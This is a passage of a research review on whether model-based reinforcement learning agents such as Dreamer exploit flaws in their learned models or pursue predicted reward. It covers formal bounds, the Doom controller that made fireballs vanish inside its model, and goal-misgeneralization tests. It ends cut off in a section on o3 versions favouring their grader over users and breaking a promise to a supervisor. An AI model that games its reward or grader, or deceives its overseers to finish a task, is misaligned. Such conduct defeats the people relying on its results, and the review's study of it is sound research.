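
|J(π, M) − J(π, M̂)| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γ L_r (1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π)) ]

- J(π, M) and J(π, M̂) are, as before, the real and predicted returns of policy π, and γ is the discount factor.
- ε_rew is the reward head's largest error for any state and action.
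- ε_dyn is the largest distance, for any state and action, between the predicted next state and the real one.
- L_f, L_r and L_π measure steepness. They are the most that the real next state, the real reward and the policy's action can change per unit of change in their inputs.

The first term is the discounted sum of an error of ε_rew at every step. The second comes from the imagined state drifting from the real one, by at most ε_dyn after one step. At the next step that error can grow by a factor of L_f (1 + L_π), because the policy also acts differently in the wrong state, and the model then adds another ε_dyn. The resulting change in reward is at most L_r (1 + L_π) times the drift. The total stays finite only if γ L_f (1 + L_π) is below 1, which the proof assumes.

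With γ = 0.9, L_f and L_π at 0.5 and L_r at 1, the formula multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by about 42. If both errors are 0.01, the returns differ by at most 0.52, and the dynamics error accounts for about four fifths of that bound. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a similar result for latent states, in which a reward model that is accurate at every single step still scores a long rollout wrongly because its inputs have drifted.

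Timor and colleagues checked the bound on 525 combinations of environment, policy and faulty model (150 synthetic and 375 from a standard family of control problems), and it held in all of them. It was also very loose: at the pooled median, it was about 65 times the actual gap. But in the worst cases the gap came within 0.1 per cent of the bound, so dividing the bound by 65 would not give a reliable estimate of the gap.

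The steepness condition is a bigger obstacle for Dreamer. If objects stay where they are when nothing touches them, two different arrangements are still just as different one step later, so L_f is at least 1. With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, L_π would then have to be below about 0.003, and an actor with so low an L_π would barely react to anything. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the condition fails.

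They also measured how quickly the two errors shrink with more data, in an artificial environment built from random networks. Ten times as much data cut the reward error by a factor of about 9 and the dynamics error by only about 1.3. This suggests that the dynamics error will usually be the larger problem once there is plenty of data. But these are average errors on new data from the same source as the training data. The bound uses the worst error anywhere, including in states that no recording covers, and errors in those states matter most for an actor drawn to overrated states.

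### Reversed rankings

A large gap between predicted and real return can be harmless, as with the reward head that predicts 5 too much everywhere. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define model exploitation by rankings. Let T be the real dynamics and T̂ the learned dynamics, with the same reward function for both. The pair is exploitable, within some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

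J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T̂(π′) > J_T̂(π)

So π is really better, but the model prefers π′.

They adapted this from the definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). That definition compares two reward functions under the same dynamics. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the attic than the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always cleans a given room or never does.

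The second reward function also fails if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else has an expected reward of 0.5 under both the robot's reward function and the owner's. A policy that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the robot's and 1 under the owner's, so the two functions rank these policies in opposite orders. Such reversals can appear because random policies can have expected rewards between those of the deterministic ones.

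Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that, with imperfect dynamics, exploitation is unavoidable on any set of policies that contains an open subset. Such a set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The only exceptions are when the two models rank all the policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't prevent exploitation, because those sets also contain open subsets.

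Most of the proof concerns the gradients of real and predicted return. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, the gradient of its real return is (1, 0), and the gradient of its predicted return is (1, 0.1). The gradients point in almost the same direction, but changing the two numbers in the proportion −0.05 to 1 lowers the real return and raises the predicted return, each at a rate of 0.05. A small enough step in that direction therefore produces a policy that the model wrongly ranks above the original. To avoid this, the two gradients must point in exactly the same direction everywhere, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the two models then agree on every ranking.

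The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. Even then, a Dreamer actor might have far fewer weights than there are states, so the policies it can represent need not contain an open subset. The gradient step still works for such an actor. Wherever the gradients of real and predicted return with respect to its weights are nonzero and point in different directions, some small change to the weights raises one return and lowers the other.

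This definition of exploitation keeps the reward function fixed, so it excludes a faulty reward head. In the paper's terms that is reward hacking, and the same theorem covers it, because the theorem applies to value functions whether they differ in dynamics or in reward. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that every reversal caused by wrong dynamics could also come from a wrong reward function, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, if the reward depends only on which of two buttons the agent presses, dynamics errors can't change the ranking, but a reward head that mixes up the buttons reverses it completely.

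### The safe horizon

Most tiny reversals don't matter in practice. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also ask when a model avoids reversals larger than some tolerance ε, where the real environment prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

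H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For a transition error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. That corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

The proof uses a bound from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024). Older versions of this bound added another 1 per cent of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total passed 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions. With δ = 0.01, at least 99 per cent of that overlap remains after each step. A policy that really earns 1 at every step has a return of 11 at this horizon, and its predicted return is at least 1/(1 − 0.99γ) = 10. The model can't mispredict any policy's return by more than 1, so it can't rank one policy more than 1 above another that is really better by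 more than 1.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the limit is exact with an example that can be pictured as a robot on a ledge. The robot earns 1 for every step it stays up and nothing after it falls. One action is safe, and the other has a 1 per cent chance of causing a fall. The model swaps the two actions. At a horizon of 11, the true value of always choosing the safe action is 11 and that of always choosing the risky one is 10, but the model reverses these values. At a horizon of 101, the true values are 101 and 50.5, so the same 1 per cent error halves the return.

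The formula for H assumes a perfect reward function, but Lobel and Parr's bound also has a term for reward error. When the same argument includes that term, errors in the reward head shorten the safe horizon. In the case above, an error of up to 0.01 shortens it from 11 steps to about 10.5, and an error of up to 0.1 shortens it to about 6.7.

"Safe" is also weaker here than it sounds. Lobel and Parr note that the policy the model ranks best can fall short of the true best policy by up to twice the bound, because the model can underrate the better policy and overrate the worse one, each by as much as the bound. With a bound of 1, an actor could lose up to 2 out of 11 even though the model's error on each policy stays within the bound.

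DreamerV3's discount factor gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. At that horizon, guaranteeing a tolerance of 1 means the model can misplace at most about 0.0009 per cent of the probability in its worst state. A tolerance of 33, a tenth of the largest possible return, still allows only about 0.03 per cent. Nobody could check that a model learned from images meets either limit, because that would require testing states the agent has never seen. Dreamer's short imagined rollouts don't solve this by themselves, since the critic estimates all reward beyond them and learns mostly from the same model.

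A model that misses the guarantee may still not be badly exploitable. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared their limit with actual reversals in an environment with three states and a horizon of 10. One faulty model misplaced up to 81 per cent of the probability, but its largest reversal was 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. Another misplaced up to 64 per cent and had a reversal of 4.35. The second model was far more exploitable despite its smaller error, so the location of errors can matter more than their size.

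### From a misranked pair to a trained actor

A misranked pair of policies only matters if training leads to it. In the example with a real gradient of (1, 0) and a predicted gradient of (1, 0.1), a harmful step exists, but training wouldn't take it. The actor's update follows the predicted gradient, and a small step in that direction also raises real return. For small steps, following the predicted gradient lowers real return only when the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, a much larger disagreement than the theorem requires.

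Skalse and colleagues make the same point about reward hacking, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts many harmless pairs as hackable. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward function ranks solving climate change below washing a plate. Most people would disagree with that ranking, but the robot would never solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

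The robot on the ledge is at the other extreme. It has only two actions, the model ranks the wrong one higher, and the real and predicted gradients point in opposite directions from the start. Any competent training method would teach it to take the risky action. If the agent kept collecting experience, real falls would probably soon correct the model. The theorem compares the real environment with one fixed model, so it applies again to the corrected model, which will also misrank some pairs of policies unless its rankings are now perfect. The theorem doesn't establish whether those pairs are near the policies the actor will try next.

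## Experiments in which policies exploited a learned model

A proof can show that a learned model misranks some policies, but it takes an experiment to show whether training leads to them. Training did lead to such policies in the best-known case, *World Models*, in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a scenario from the shooting game Doom. In their first experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing.

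### Survival in a virtual game

In the scenario, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second network, with a memory, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together, the networks formed a virtual game that the controller could play. Each step survived is worth one point, so the model didn't need a separate output to predict reward. Any difference between virtual and real scores therefore had to come from errors in the dynamics or in the predictions of death.

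The controller had only 1,088 weights. An evolution strategy trained it by testing many sets of weights in the virtual game, then choosing new sets closer to those that survived longest. This method uses neither gradients through the model nor a critic, so misleading gradients and bad value estimates can't explain why the controller exploited the model.

In games simulated by the learned model, the controller used two tricks that don't work in the real game. In some games it kept the monsters from ever firing a shot, and in others it moved in a way that made a fireball vanish as it began to form.

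Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks among the next states it considers possible. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score in the virtual game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
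| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 ± 108 in the real game, so at the two lowest temperatures the controller did no better than chance there, although it survived more than ten times as long in the virtual game. The recordings may have contributed to this, because if random play lasts about 210 steps on average, a virtual game of 2,000 steps is far longer than most of the games the model learned from.

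The first row is weak evidence of exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the virtual monsters failed to fire whatever the player did, so nearly every controller got a perfect score. Evolution therefore had almost no differences in score to select on, and controllers could not learn to dodge from that model. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that a controller sought predicted reward in the behavioural sense, because its own movements triggered the model's error.

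### Why randomness helped

A trick for extinguishing fireballs presumably depends on the model responding to certain moves the same way each time. Random sampling makes the response unreliable, so the trick yields less reward. Random sampling also brings the fireballs back. The model represents the future as a mixture of distinct possibilities, such as a monster firing or holding still, and at low temperatures the virtual game stayed in the possibilities without fireballs.

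At a temperature of 1.15, the virtual game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game. At 1.30, its real score fell again but varied much less from game to game. The temperature therefore needs tuning, and choosing it by the virtual score would not work, because that score is highest at 0.10, where the real score is lowest.

Ha and Schmidhuber also suspected that the controller had too much information, because its input included the hidden state of the predicting network. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. The controller could look for moves that manipulate this memory directly. Dreamer's actor has the same kind of access because its latent state includes the world model's recurrent memory. Removing this access would also take away useful information, though. In a car-racing task where the controller trained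 in the real environment, adding the hidden state raised the average score from 632 to 906.

The experiment can't show what the controller was seeking. In the virtual game, staying alive is the same as keeping the hidden state where the model predicts survival, so the controller would behave the same way whichever it sought.

Dreamer's policy should find it harder to exploit its model this way, because its rollouts last about 15 steps, compared with up to 2,100 in the earlier system, and Dreamer keeps adding new experience to its dataset. Ha and Schmidhuber collected data only once, but they recommended repeated collection for harder tasks.

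### Reward for screens that the real game never shows

Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, studied reward prediction, which the Doom model lacked. In a simple game called Shooter, a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in the middle of a target earns 20. The agent picks each action by simulating 50 random continuations of every option and comparing the average scores.

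The dynamics model predicted each pixel of the next screen from a small patch of the current one. In one version of the experiment, the patch was too small for the model to predict explosions correctly. Talvitie combined this model with a "perfect" reward function, which detected the explosions that appear in the real game and returned the correct number of points.

Planning failed because the model's explosions were misshapen, so the reward function failed to detect them and gave no points for a hit. Each simulated shot still deducted 1 point, which made firing look like a pure loss. A reward function can thus be correct on every screen of the real game and still be useless inside a flawed model. The error was the opposite of the one in Doom, because here the agent missed reward that was available in the real game.

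To correct this, Talvitie ran the model and the real game side by side with the same actions, and trained the reward model to predict the real reward from the model's predicted screen. If the predicted screen shows a misshapen explosion when the real game awards 20 points, the reward model learns that this shape is worth 20. With this reward model and a dynamics model also trained on its own flawed predictions, the agent did about as well as one with perfect dynamics.

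A proof supports the remedy. Let sₜ be the real state after some sequence of actions and zₜ the model's state after the same sequence. The average error in the predicted return over T steps is then at most

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E| r(sₜ, aₜ) − r̂(zₜ, aₜ) |, summed from t = 1 to T

This formula does not require zₜ to resemble sₜ. The model can predict the return correctly even when it predicts the wrong screens, as long as the reward model gives each wrong screen the correct score.

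The proof assumes a deterministic environment and actions chosen without looking at the state. Talvitie's random continuations meet the second condition, but a Dreamer actor doesn't, because it chooses each action based on the imagined state. Once the imagined state differs from the real one, the actor may choose a different action from the one taken in the real environment, and the real reward then doesn't correspond to the imagined action. That may be one reason Li, Tian and colleagues got mixed results in 2026 when they trained a Dreamer-style reward head on imagined states.

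### The value of states that cannot occur

Even if every predicted reward is right, an agent can still act badly because its estimates of future reward are wrong. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, tested this in BorderWorld, a grid of 42 by 42 cells with a goal in the centre. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The agent can never enter the border around the edge.

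They gave the agents a model with one flaw, which was that it predicted that the agent could step into the border. They also set all initial values to 1. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state and repeatedly moves it towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. In a simulated step into the border, r is correctly 0, but the value of s′ is still close to its arbitrary starting value of 1. The update therefore gives a high value to walking into the wall. Real experience can't correct the value of the border cell directly, because the agent can never stand there.

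Aminmansour and colleagues compared several ways of using the model, with 30 runs of 250,000 steps for each. Agents that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states earned some reward early on but hardly any later. After 100,000 steps, they assigned high values to states all along the border and went there instead of to the goal. Two methods that updated only towards the values of real states kept reaching the goal. Both work backwards from a real state to the states that might have led to it.

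BorderWorld is designed to produce this failure, so the tests on three standard tasks matter more. In those tests, the models learned from 100,000 recorded steps and had only the errors that arose naturally. In Catcher and Puddleworld, all three vulnerable methods did worse than Q-learning without a model. In the third task, balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three did better than Q-learning.

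These agents have no separate actor, and they learn from real steps as well as simulated ones. But Dreamer's critic also has to estimate the value of a simulated state at the end of every rollout, so a similar error could reach its actor.

### Failure with perfect dynamics

The errors so far all came from a flawed dynamics model. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) removed that flaw and found that many agents performed worse.

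They studied offline agents, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. Such an agent trains on short rollouts that start from recorded states, often only one to five steps long, and a critic estimates the reward beyond them. The leading methods also subtract a penalty wherever the learned dynamics are uncertain. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the true ones, which brings the uncertainty, and so the penalty, down to zero. The table gives five of their nine results for MOBILE, the strongest of these methods, and for RAVL, a method of their own:

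| Simulated robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

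Short rollouts cause this. Some states lie so far from the recordings that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. The critic's estimate for such an "edge-of-reach" state goes into the training targets of earlier states, but the rollout ends before the critic can learn the state's own value, so the estimate is arbitrary and stays uncorrected.

An error of ε in the estimate for the last state of a k-step rollout adds an error of γᵏ⁻ᵗ ε to the estimate at step t. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps, 91 per cent of the error reaches the first imagined state. The actor then chooses the actions with the highest estimates, which tend to be overestimates (the optimiser's curse).

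Sims and colleagues trained a policy in a simple environment, a flat surface where each action moves the agent. The model's dynamics and rewards were exact, but its rollouts lasted 10 steps while real episodes lasted 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to move towards places it had never tried, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states, which rollouts can reach only at their final step, and its performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward function. Correcting the critic at just 0.4 per cent of states prevented the failure.

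Faulty predicted rewards do not appear to have caused the trouble on the robot tasks. Without a penalty, the critic's estimates there climbed above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, such a value would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step. The predicted rewards averaged below 5 and closely matched the true ones, for example 4.89 against 5.01 for one Halfcheetah dataset.

The policy on the flat surface had access to correct predictions of every reward and still went elsewhere, so a better reward head wouldn't have helped. It was pursuing predicted return, which includes the critic's estimate of rewards beyond the rollout. In the behavioural sense, "seeking predicted reward" should therefore mean seeking predicted return.

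RAVL trains several critics and uses their lowest estimate. The critics' estimates tend to be similar for states they have trained on and to differ for other states, so taking the minimum mostly lowers the estimates for edge-of-reach states. Sims and colleagues also added the method to an offline version of DreamerV2 that learns from images with five-step rollouts. The method helped a lot on recordings of moderately skilled and expert behaviour, and less on more varied recordings. This fits the edge-of-reach explanation, because varied recordings give the rollouts more starting states and should leave fewer states at the edge.

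### When the agent keeps acting

An agent that keeps collecting experience can correct this problem. If its actor heads for an edge-of-reach state, the agent goes there in the real environment and records what happens. Later rollouts can then start from that state, which lets the critic learn its value. The offline agent's rollouts start from the same set of states however long it trains.

New data can correct a model's mistake only if acting on the mistake produces the relevant experience. Aminmansour and colleagues tested this on their three standard tasks by comparing a fixed model with one that they updated every 32 steps, with the agents continuing to act in both cases. Updating generally helped the methods that simulate forwards, but the methods that had failed with a fixed model still mostly did no better than plain Q-learning. Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that correction can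 take a long time, during which the agent acts badly, and that a model may get worse in one region while it improves in another.

They also point out that new data may never correct a value that is too low, as with the underrated corner of the maze. *Dream-MPC* gives a 2026 example from a task where a simulated dog has to run. The agent, TD-MPC2, normally searches through possible actions before each move. A version trained without this search was used to estimate the value of episodes played by a much better policy. Its estimates were far too low and nearly the same for every episode, which suggests that it had never encountered such high returns in training. The version trained with the search, which tries a wider range of actions, made much smaller errors. Its estimates of its own returns started out too high and ended up too low, as one would expect if acting corrects overestimates faster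 than underestimates, though the cause isn't certain.

The clearest evidence against widespread exploitation comes from the same paper, which found small gaps between predicted and actual returns in the Acrobot task, where the agent controls a two-link arm. The agent was Dreamer with an added planner. It kept collecting data throughout training and had no penalty for uncertainty. So using a learned model doesn't always lead to a result like the one in Doom, even without special protection against exploitation.

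But the agent wasn't very good at the task, averaging 147 points out of a possible 1,000, compared with 134 for Dreamer without the planner. The model didn't predict much more reward than this agent got, but the result doesn't show what would happen with a policy optimized harder against the model. The paper attributes the small gap between predicted and actual reward to the short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step. A Dreamer actor on its own also uses a short horizon but doesn't replan.

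### Penalties for uncertainty

Instead of waiting for new data, one can make doubtful predictions less attractive. The usual approach in offline learning is to replace the predicted reward with

r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u measures uncertainty, often as the disagreement between several models trained on the same data, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Such a penalty could have stopped the actor that ran off the end of its data in the earlier example, provided that the models disagreed enough beyond the last record.

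Sims and colleagues argue that these penalties have worked largely by accident. Dynamics models disagree most far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so a penalty meant to address errors in the dynamics also limits bad value estimates. In three datasets, the correlation between one widely used penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics was between 0.27 and 0.49. The overlap is only partial, but it would explain why MOBILE collapsed when using the true dynamics removed its penalty.

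*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to DreamerV3, with a filter instead of a penalty. Five small networks predict the encoding of the next image, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. The filter flags an imagined state if the disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that depth in the rollout. If it flags at least a quarter of the states in a rollout, the actor and critic don't train on that rollout.

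In a driving simulator, the average reward rose from 375 to 476 and the distance driven from 391 to 502 metres. Measured crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064, but stayed about the same per metre. On six robot-control tasks, the average score rose from 456.5 to 607.9. Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which DreamerV3 does much worse from images than from exact measurements, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks.

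These figures also include the effect of a second change, which gives the actor a bonus, rather than a penalty, for seeking out uncertain states. The bonus makes sense for an agent that keeps acting, because visiting those states produces data that the model lacks. For an offline agent, it would encourage mistakes that no new data could correct. In the driving task, the filter and the bonus each improved on DreamerV3 alone, and the combination did best. Liu and colleagues measured real performance rather than the gap between predicted and real return, so their results support the filter but don't directly show that the actor had been exploiting its model.

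*Dream-MPC* shows that a penalty can also do harm. In one experiment, it added a penalty to the planners of two already trained agents, TD-MPC2 and BMPC. TD-MPC2's average score on eight simulated humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of that drop came from one task, Reach, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. The average over the other seven tasks fell from about 150 to 133. BMPC's score on Reach also fell sharply, but its average over the other seven tasks rose from 289 to 370.

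The formula for the penalty may explain why performance on Reach fell so much. It multiplies the average of several value estimates by their standard deviation, so if all the estimates are ten times larger, the penalty is a hundred times larger. Scores on Reach are in the thousands, while scores on most of the other tasks are a few hundred at best. The unpenalised agent actually earned about 5,000 on Reach, so the penalty probably steered the planner away from high predictions that were largely correct.

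## Behavioural tests of whether trained agents pursue reward itself

Model exploitation, as in the Doom experiment, shows that an actor goes where its model is wrong, but not whether it seeks high predicted reward. To test that, an experimenter has to separate reward from the things that usually accompany it and see which the agent follows.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which gives 10 points and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents trained with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, and then faced levels with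 the coin in a random place. They still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a simple script that moved right with random jumps got it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues put the difference down to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, and they show it jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues' comparison is slightly more consistent with the coin influencing behaviour, since their agents ran past it less often than a policy that could not see it would have.

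When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicates the experiment, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find a coin anywhere in a level.

The experiment is evidence that the original agents did not seek the coin, but it doesn't show whether they cared about reward or only about going right. The network saw one image at a time, with no memory and no reward among its inputs. A network that sought reward, and had learned to associate it with the right-hand end, would also have run right, and it would have had no way of noticing that no reward came.

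A second test, by Langosco and colleagues, addresses the question more directly. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an actor seeking high predicted return should have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the actor went through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

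The same split could arise in Dreamer. If no recorded level had a permeable wall, the imagined rollouts would probably not contain one either, and training would never have discouraged the actor from carrying on through it. Because the actor cannot read the critic's output, the result still doesn't rule out that the actor follows a cruder reward estimate of its own.

### What the reward head would have learned

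Dreamer has an additional network, the reward head, that could learn to predict reward for the wrong thing. If every recorded coin lies against the end wall, a reward head that predicts reward for reaching the wall fits the data as well as one that predicts reward for reaching the coin. An actor trained on the first head would run to the wall because that is what its training rewarded.

Anyone who repeated the coin experiment with Dreamer would therefore have to check the reward head as well as the actor. If both favoured the wall, or both favoured the coin, the actor might be seeking predicted reward or might just have learned to respond to the same feature as the head. But if the head predicted reward at the moved coin and the actor ran past it, that would be evidence against the actor seeking predicted reward in the motivational sense.

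More accurate dynamics would not correct a reward head that had learned to predict reward for the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased reward model, improving its dynamics model could make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Dreamer's actor doesn't plan, but a more accurate world model would likewise give it better practice at reaching the wall.

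Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent on predicted reward. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared the training levels with unrewarded images from 50 levels where the coin had moved. It produced two reward functions that fitted the known rewards, one for getting to the right and one for getting the coin. A human selected the coin function with one bit of feedback. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on that function's predictions alone and got the coin in 71.70 per cent of new levels, compared with 65.42 per cent for an agent trained on the average of the two functions.

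This agent practised in the game rather than in a world model, but like Dreamer's actor, it learned new behaviour from a predictor's scores. It went back for coins that the original agent ignored. This fits the objective sense well but is not evidence for or against the motivational sense, because the coin and the high score still occurred together.

The keys-and-chests experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests another test. Their agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. In Dreamer, an accurate reward head would predict zero reward for picking up a key, but the critic could assign keys a high value because they had led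 to chests in the past. An actor that hoarded keys would be following predicted return rather than predicted reward.

### The maze forecast

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a larger region during training helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

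The LessWrong forecasts about DreamerV3 concerned a network of this kind, trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five area in the corner. The forecaster who expected DreamerV3 to do better argued that Dreamer's developers had worked hard on an algorithm that builds reward maximisers, whereas Langosco and colleagues only needed one good enough to produce agents they could study. By this reasoning, a policy trained with Dreamer should look more like a reward maximiser. The forecaster offered to bet on this or put up a small bounty, and noted that the code for both the agent and the maze was available. A search in December 2026 found no report of anyone running the experiment.

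The reason given for the forecast is not very strong. The original network already got the cheese in nearly every training maze, and a better optimiser can't extract information that those mazes don't contain. Dreamer might have a different advantage in its reward head. Because the cheese could be anywhere in the five-by-five area, the reward head can predict reward well only by checking whether the mouse has reached the cheese, so it would probably learn to do that. But the actor's imagined rollouts would all start in mazes where heading for the corner was a good first move. The actor could easily learn to go to the corner first and look for cheese there, regardless of what the reward head would predict for cheese elsewhere.

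Even a perfect score would not show that the agent was a reward maximiser, because an agent that wanted cheese would score just as well. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser depends on whether the agent would choose reward without cheese, and the maze never offers that choice.

Another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues would be easier to adapt. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials (leaving out those where it had to cross the line to get there). With a Dreamer agent, one could record which object the reward head scored higher before seeing which the actor chose. If several agents trained with different random seeds had reward heads that ranked the two objects differently, one could also check whether each actor chose the object its own head scored higher.

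### Inside a Dreamer agent

Inspecting the networks directly might settle questions that behavioural tests leave open. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, found small subnetworks that the agent uses to store and act on memories. Subnetworks with as little as 0.16 per cent of the original parameters kept full performance on the task, and edits based on them changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90 per cent of the time on average. A trained Dreamer agent therefore seems fairly easy to inspect. But the study is about memory, and a subnetwork that is enough to reach a goal does not show whether the agent seeks the goal itself or the reward predicted there.

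*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examines two other world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the games Breakout and Pong. Linear readouts recovered the state of the game from the models' internal activity almost as well as more flexible readouts did, and interventions confirmed that the models use this information. An actor that takes such a representation as input would have the facts it needs to aim for broken bricks. The study doesn't address whether the actor uses them for that or to estimate the coming reward.

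*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* trains agents of the DreamerV3 family on one task after another while keeping all their earlier experience. The world model could still tell rewarding states from unrewarding ones in the old tasks, and the value estimates survived too, but the actor stopped performing those tasks. So an actor can fail to pursue states that the reward head still scores correctly. This is expected if the actor never consults the reward head. It is weaker evidence about the actor's motivation, because an actor with its own internal estimate of reward could have forgotten that estimate too.

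In the same work's remedy, the agent imagines rollouts of the old tasks, grades them with its world model and imitates the best quarter. Rollouts that reach reward rank above those that only seem likely to reach it. When the grades are wrong, the agent learns to imitate walking into lava, so here too the actor follows the grades it trains on.

The search found no study that tests whether a Dreamer actor contains an estimate of predicted reward, or that edits such an estimate to see whether behaviour changes. The edit would be more important than finding the estimate with a readout. The actor's input already contains everything the reward head uses, so a readout might well recover predicted reward from an actor that does not use it.

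### A language model and its grader

When the agent is a language model, experimenters can change what it believes about reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They tested whether the model would follow its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training, when the grader rewarded something different from what people wanted.

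They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of building a list in Python and users preferred another. The other copy's documents had these preferences reversed. They described only what each party preferred and never how a model behaved, so neither copy could simply imitate them. The measure is

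gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference over the other party's. The two parties have to disagree because, in early trials, models that had learned one party's preference tended to attribute it to the others too.

Højmark and colleagues measured three such matters of style on 14 coding tests. On average, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When two of those other parties conflicted with each other, o3's tendency to side with one over the other changed much less over training. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

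They then replaced style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

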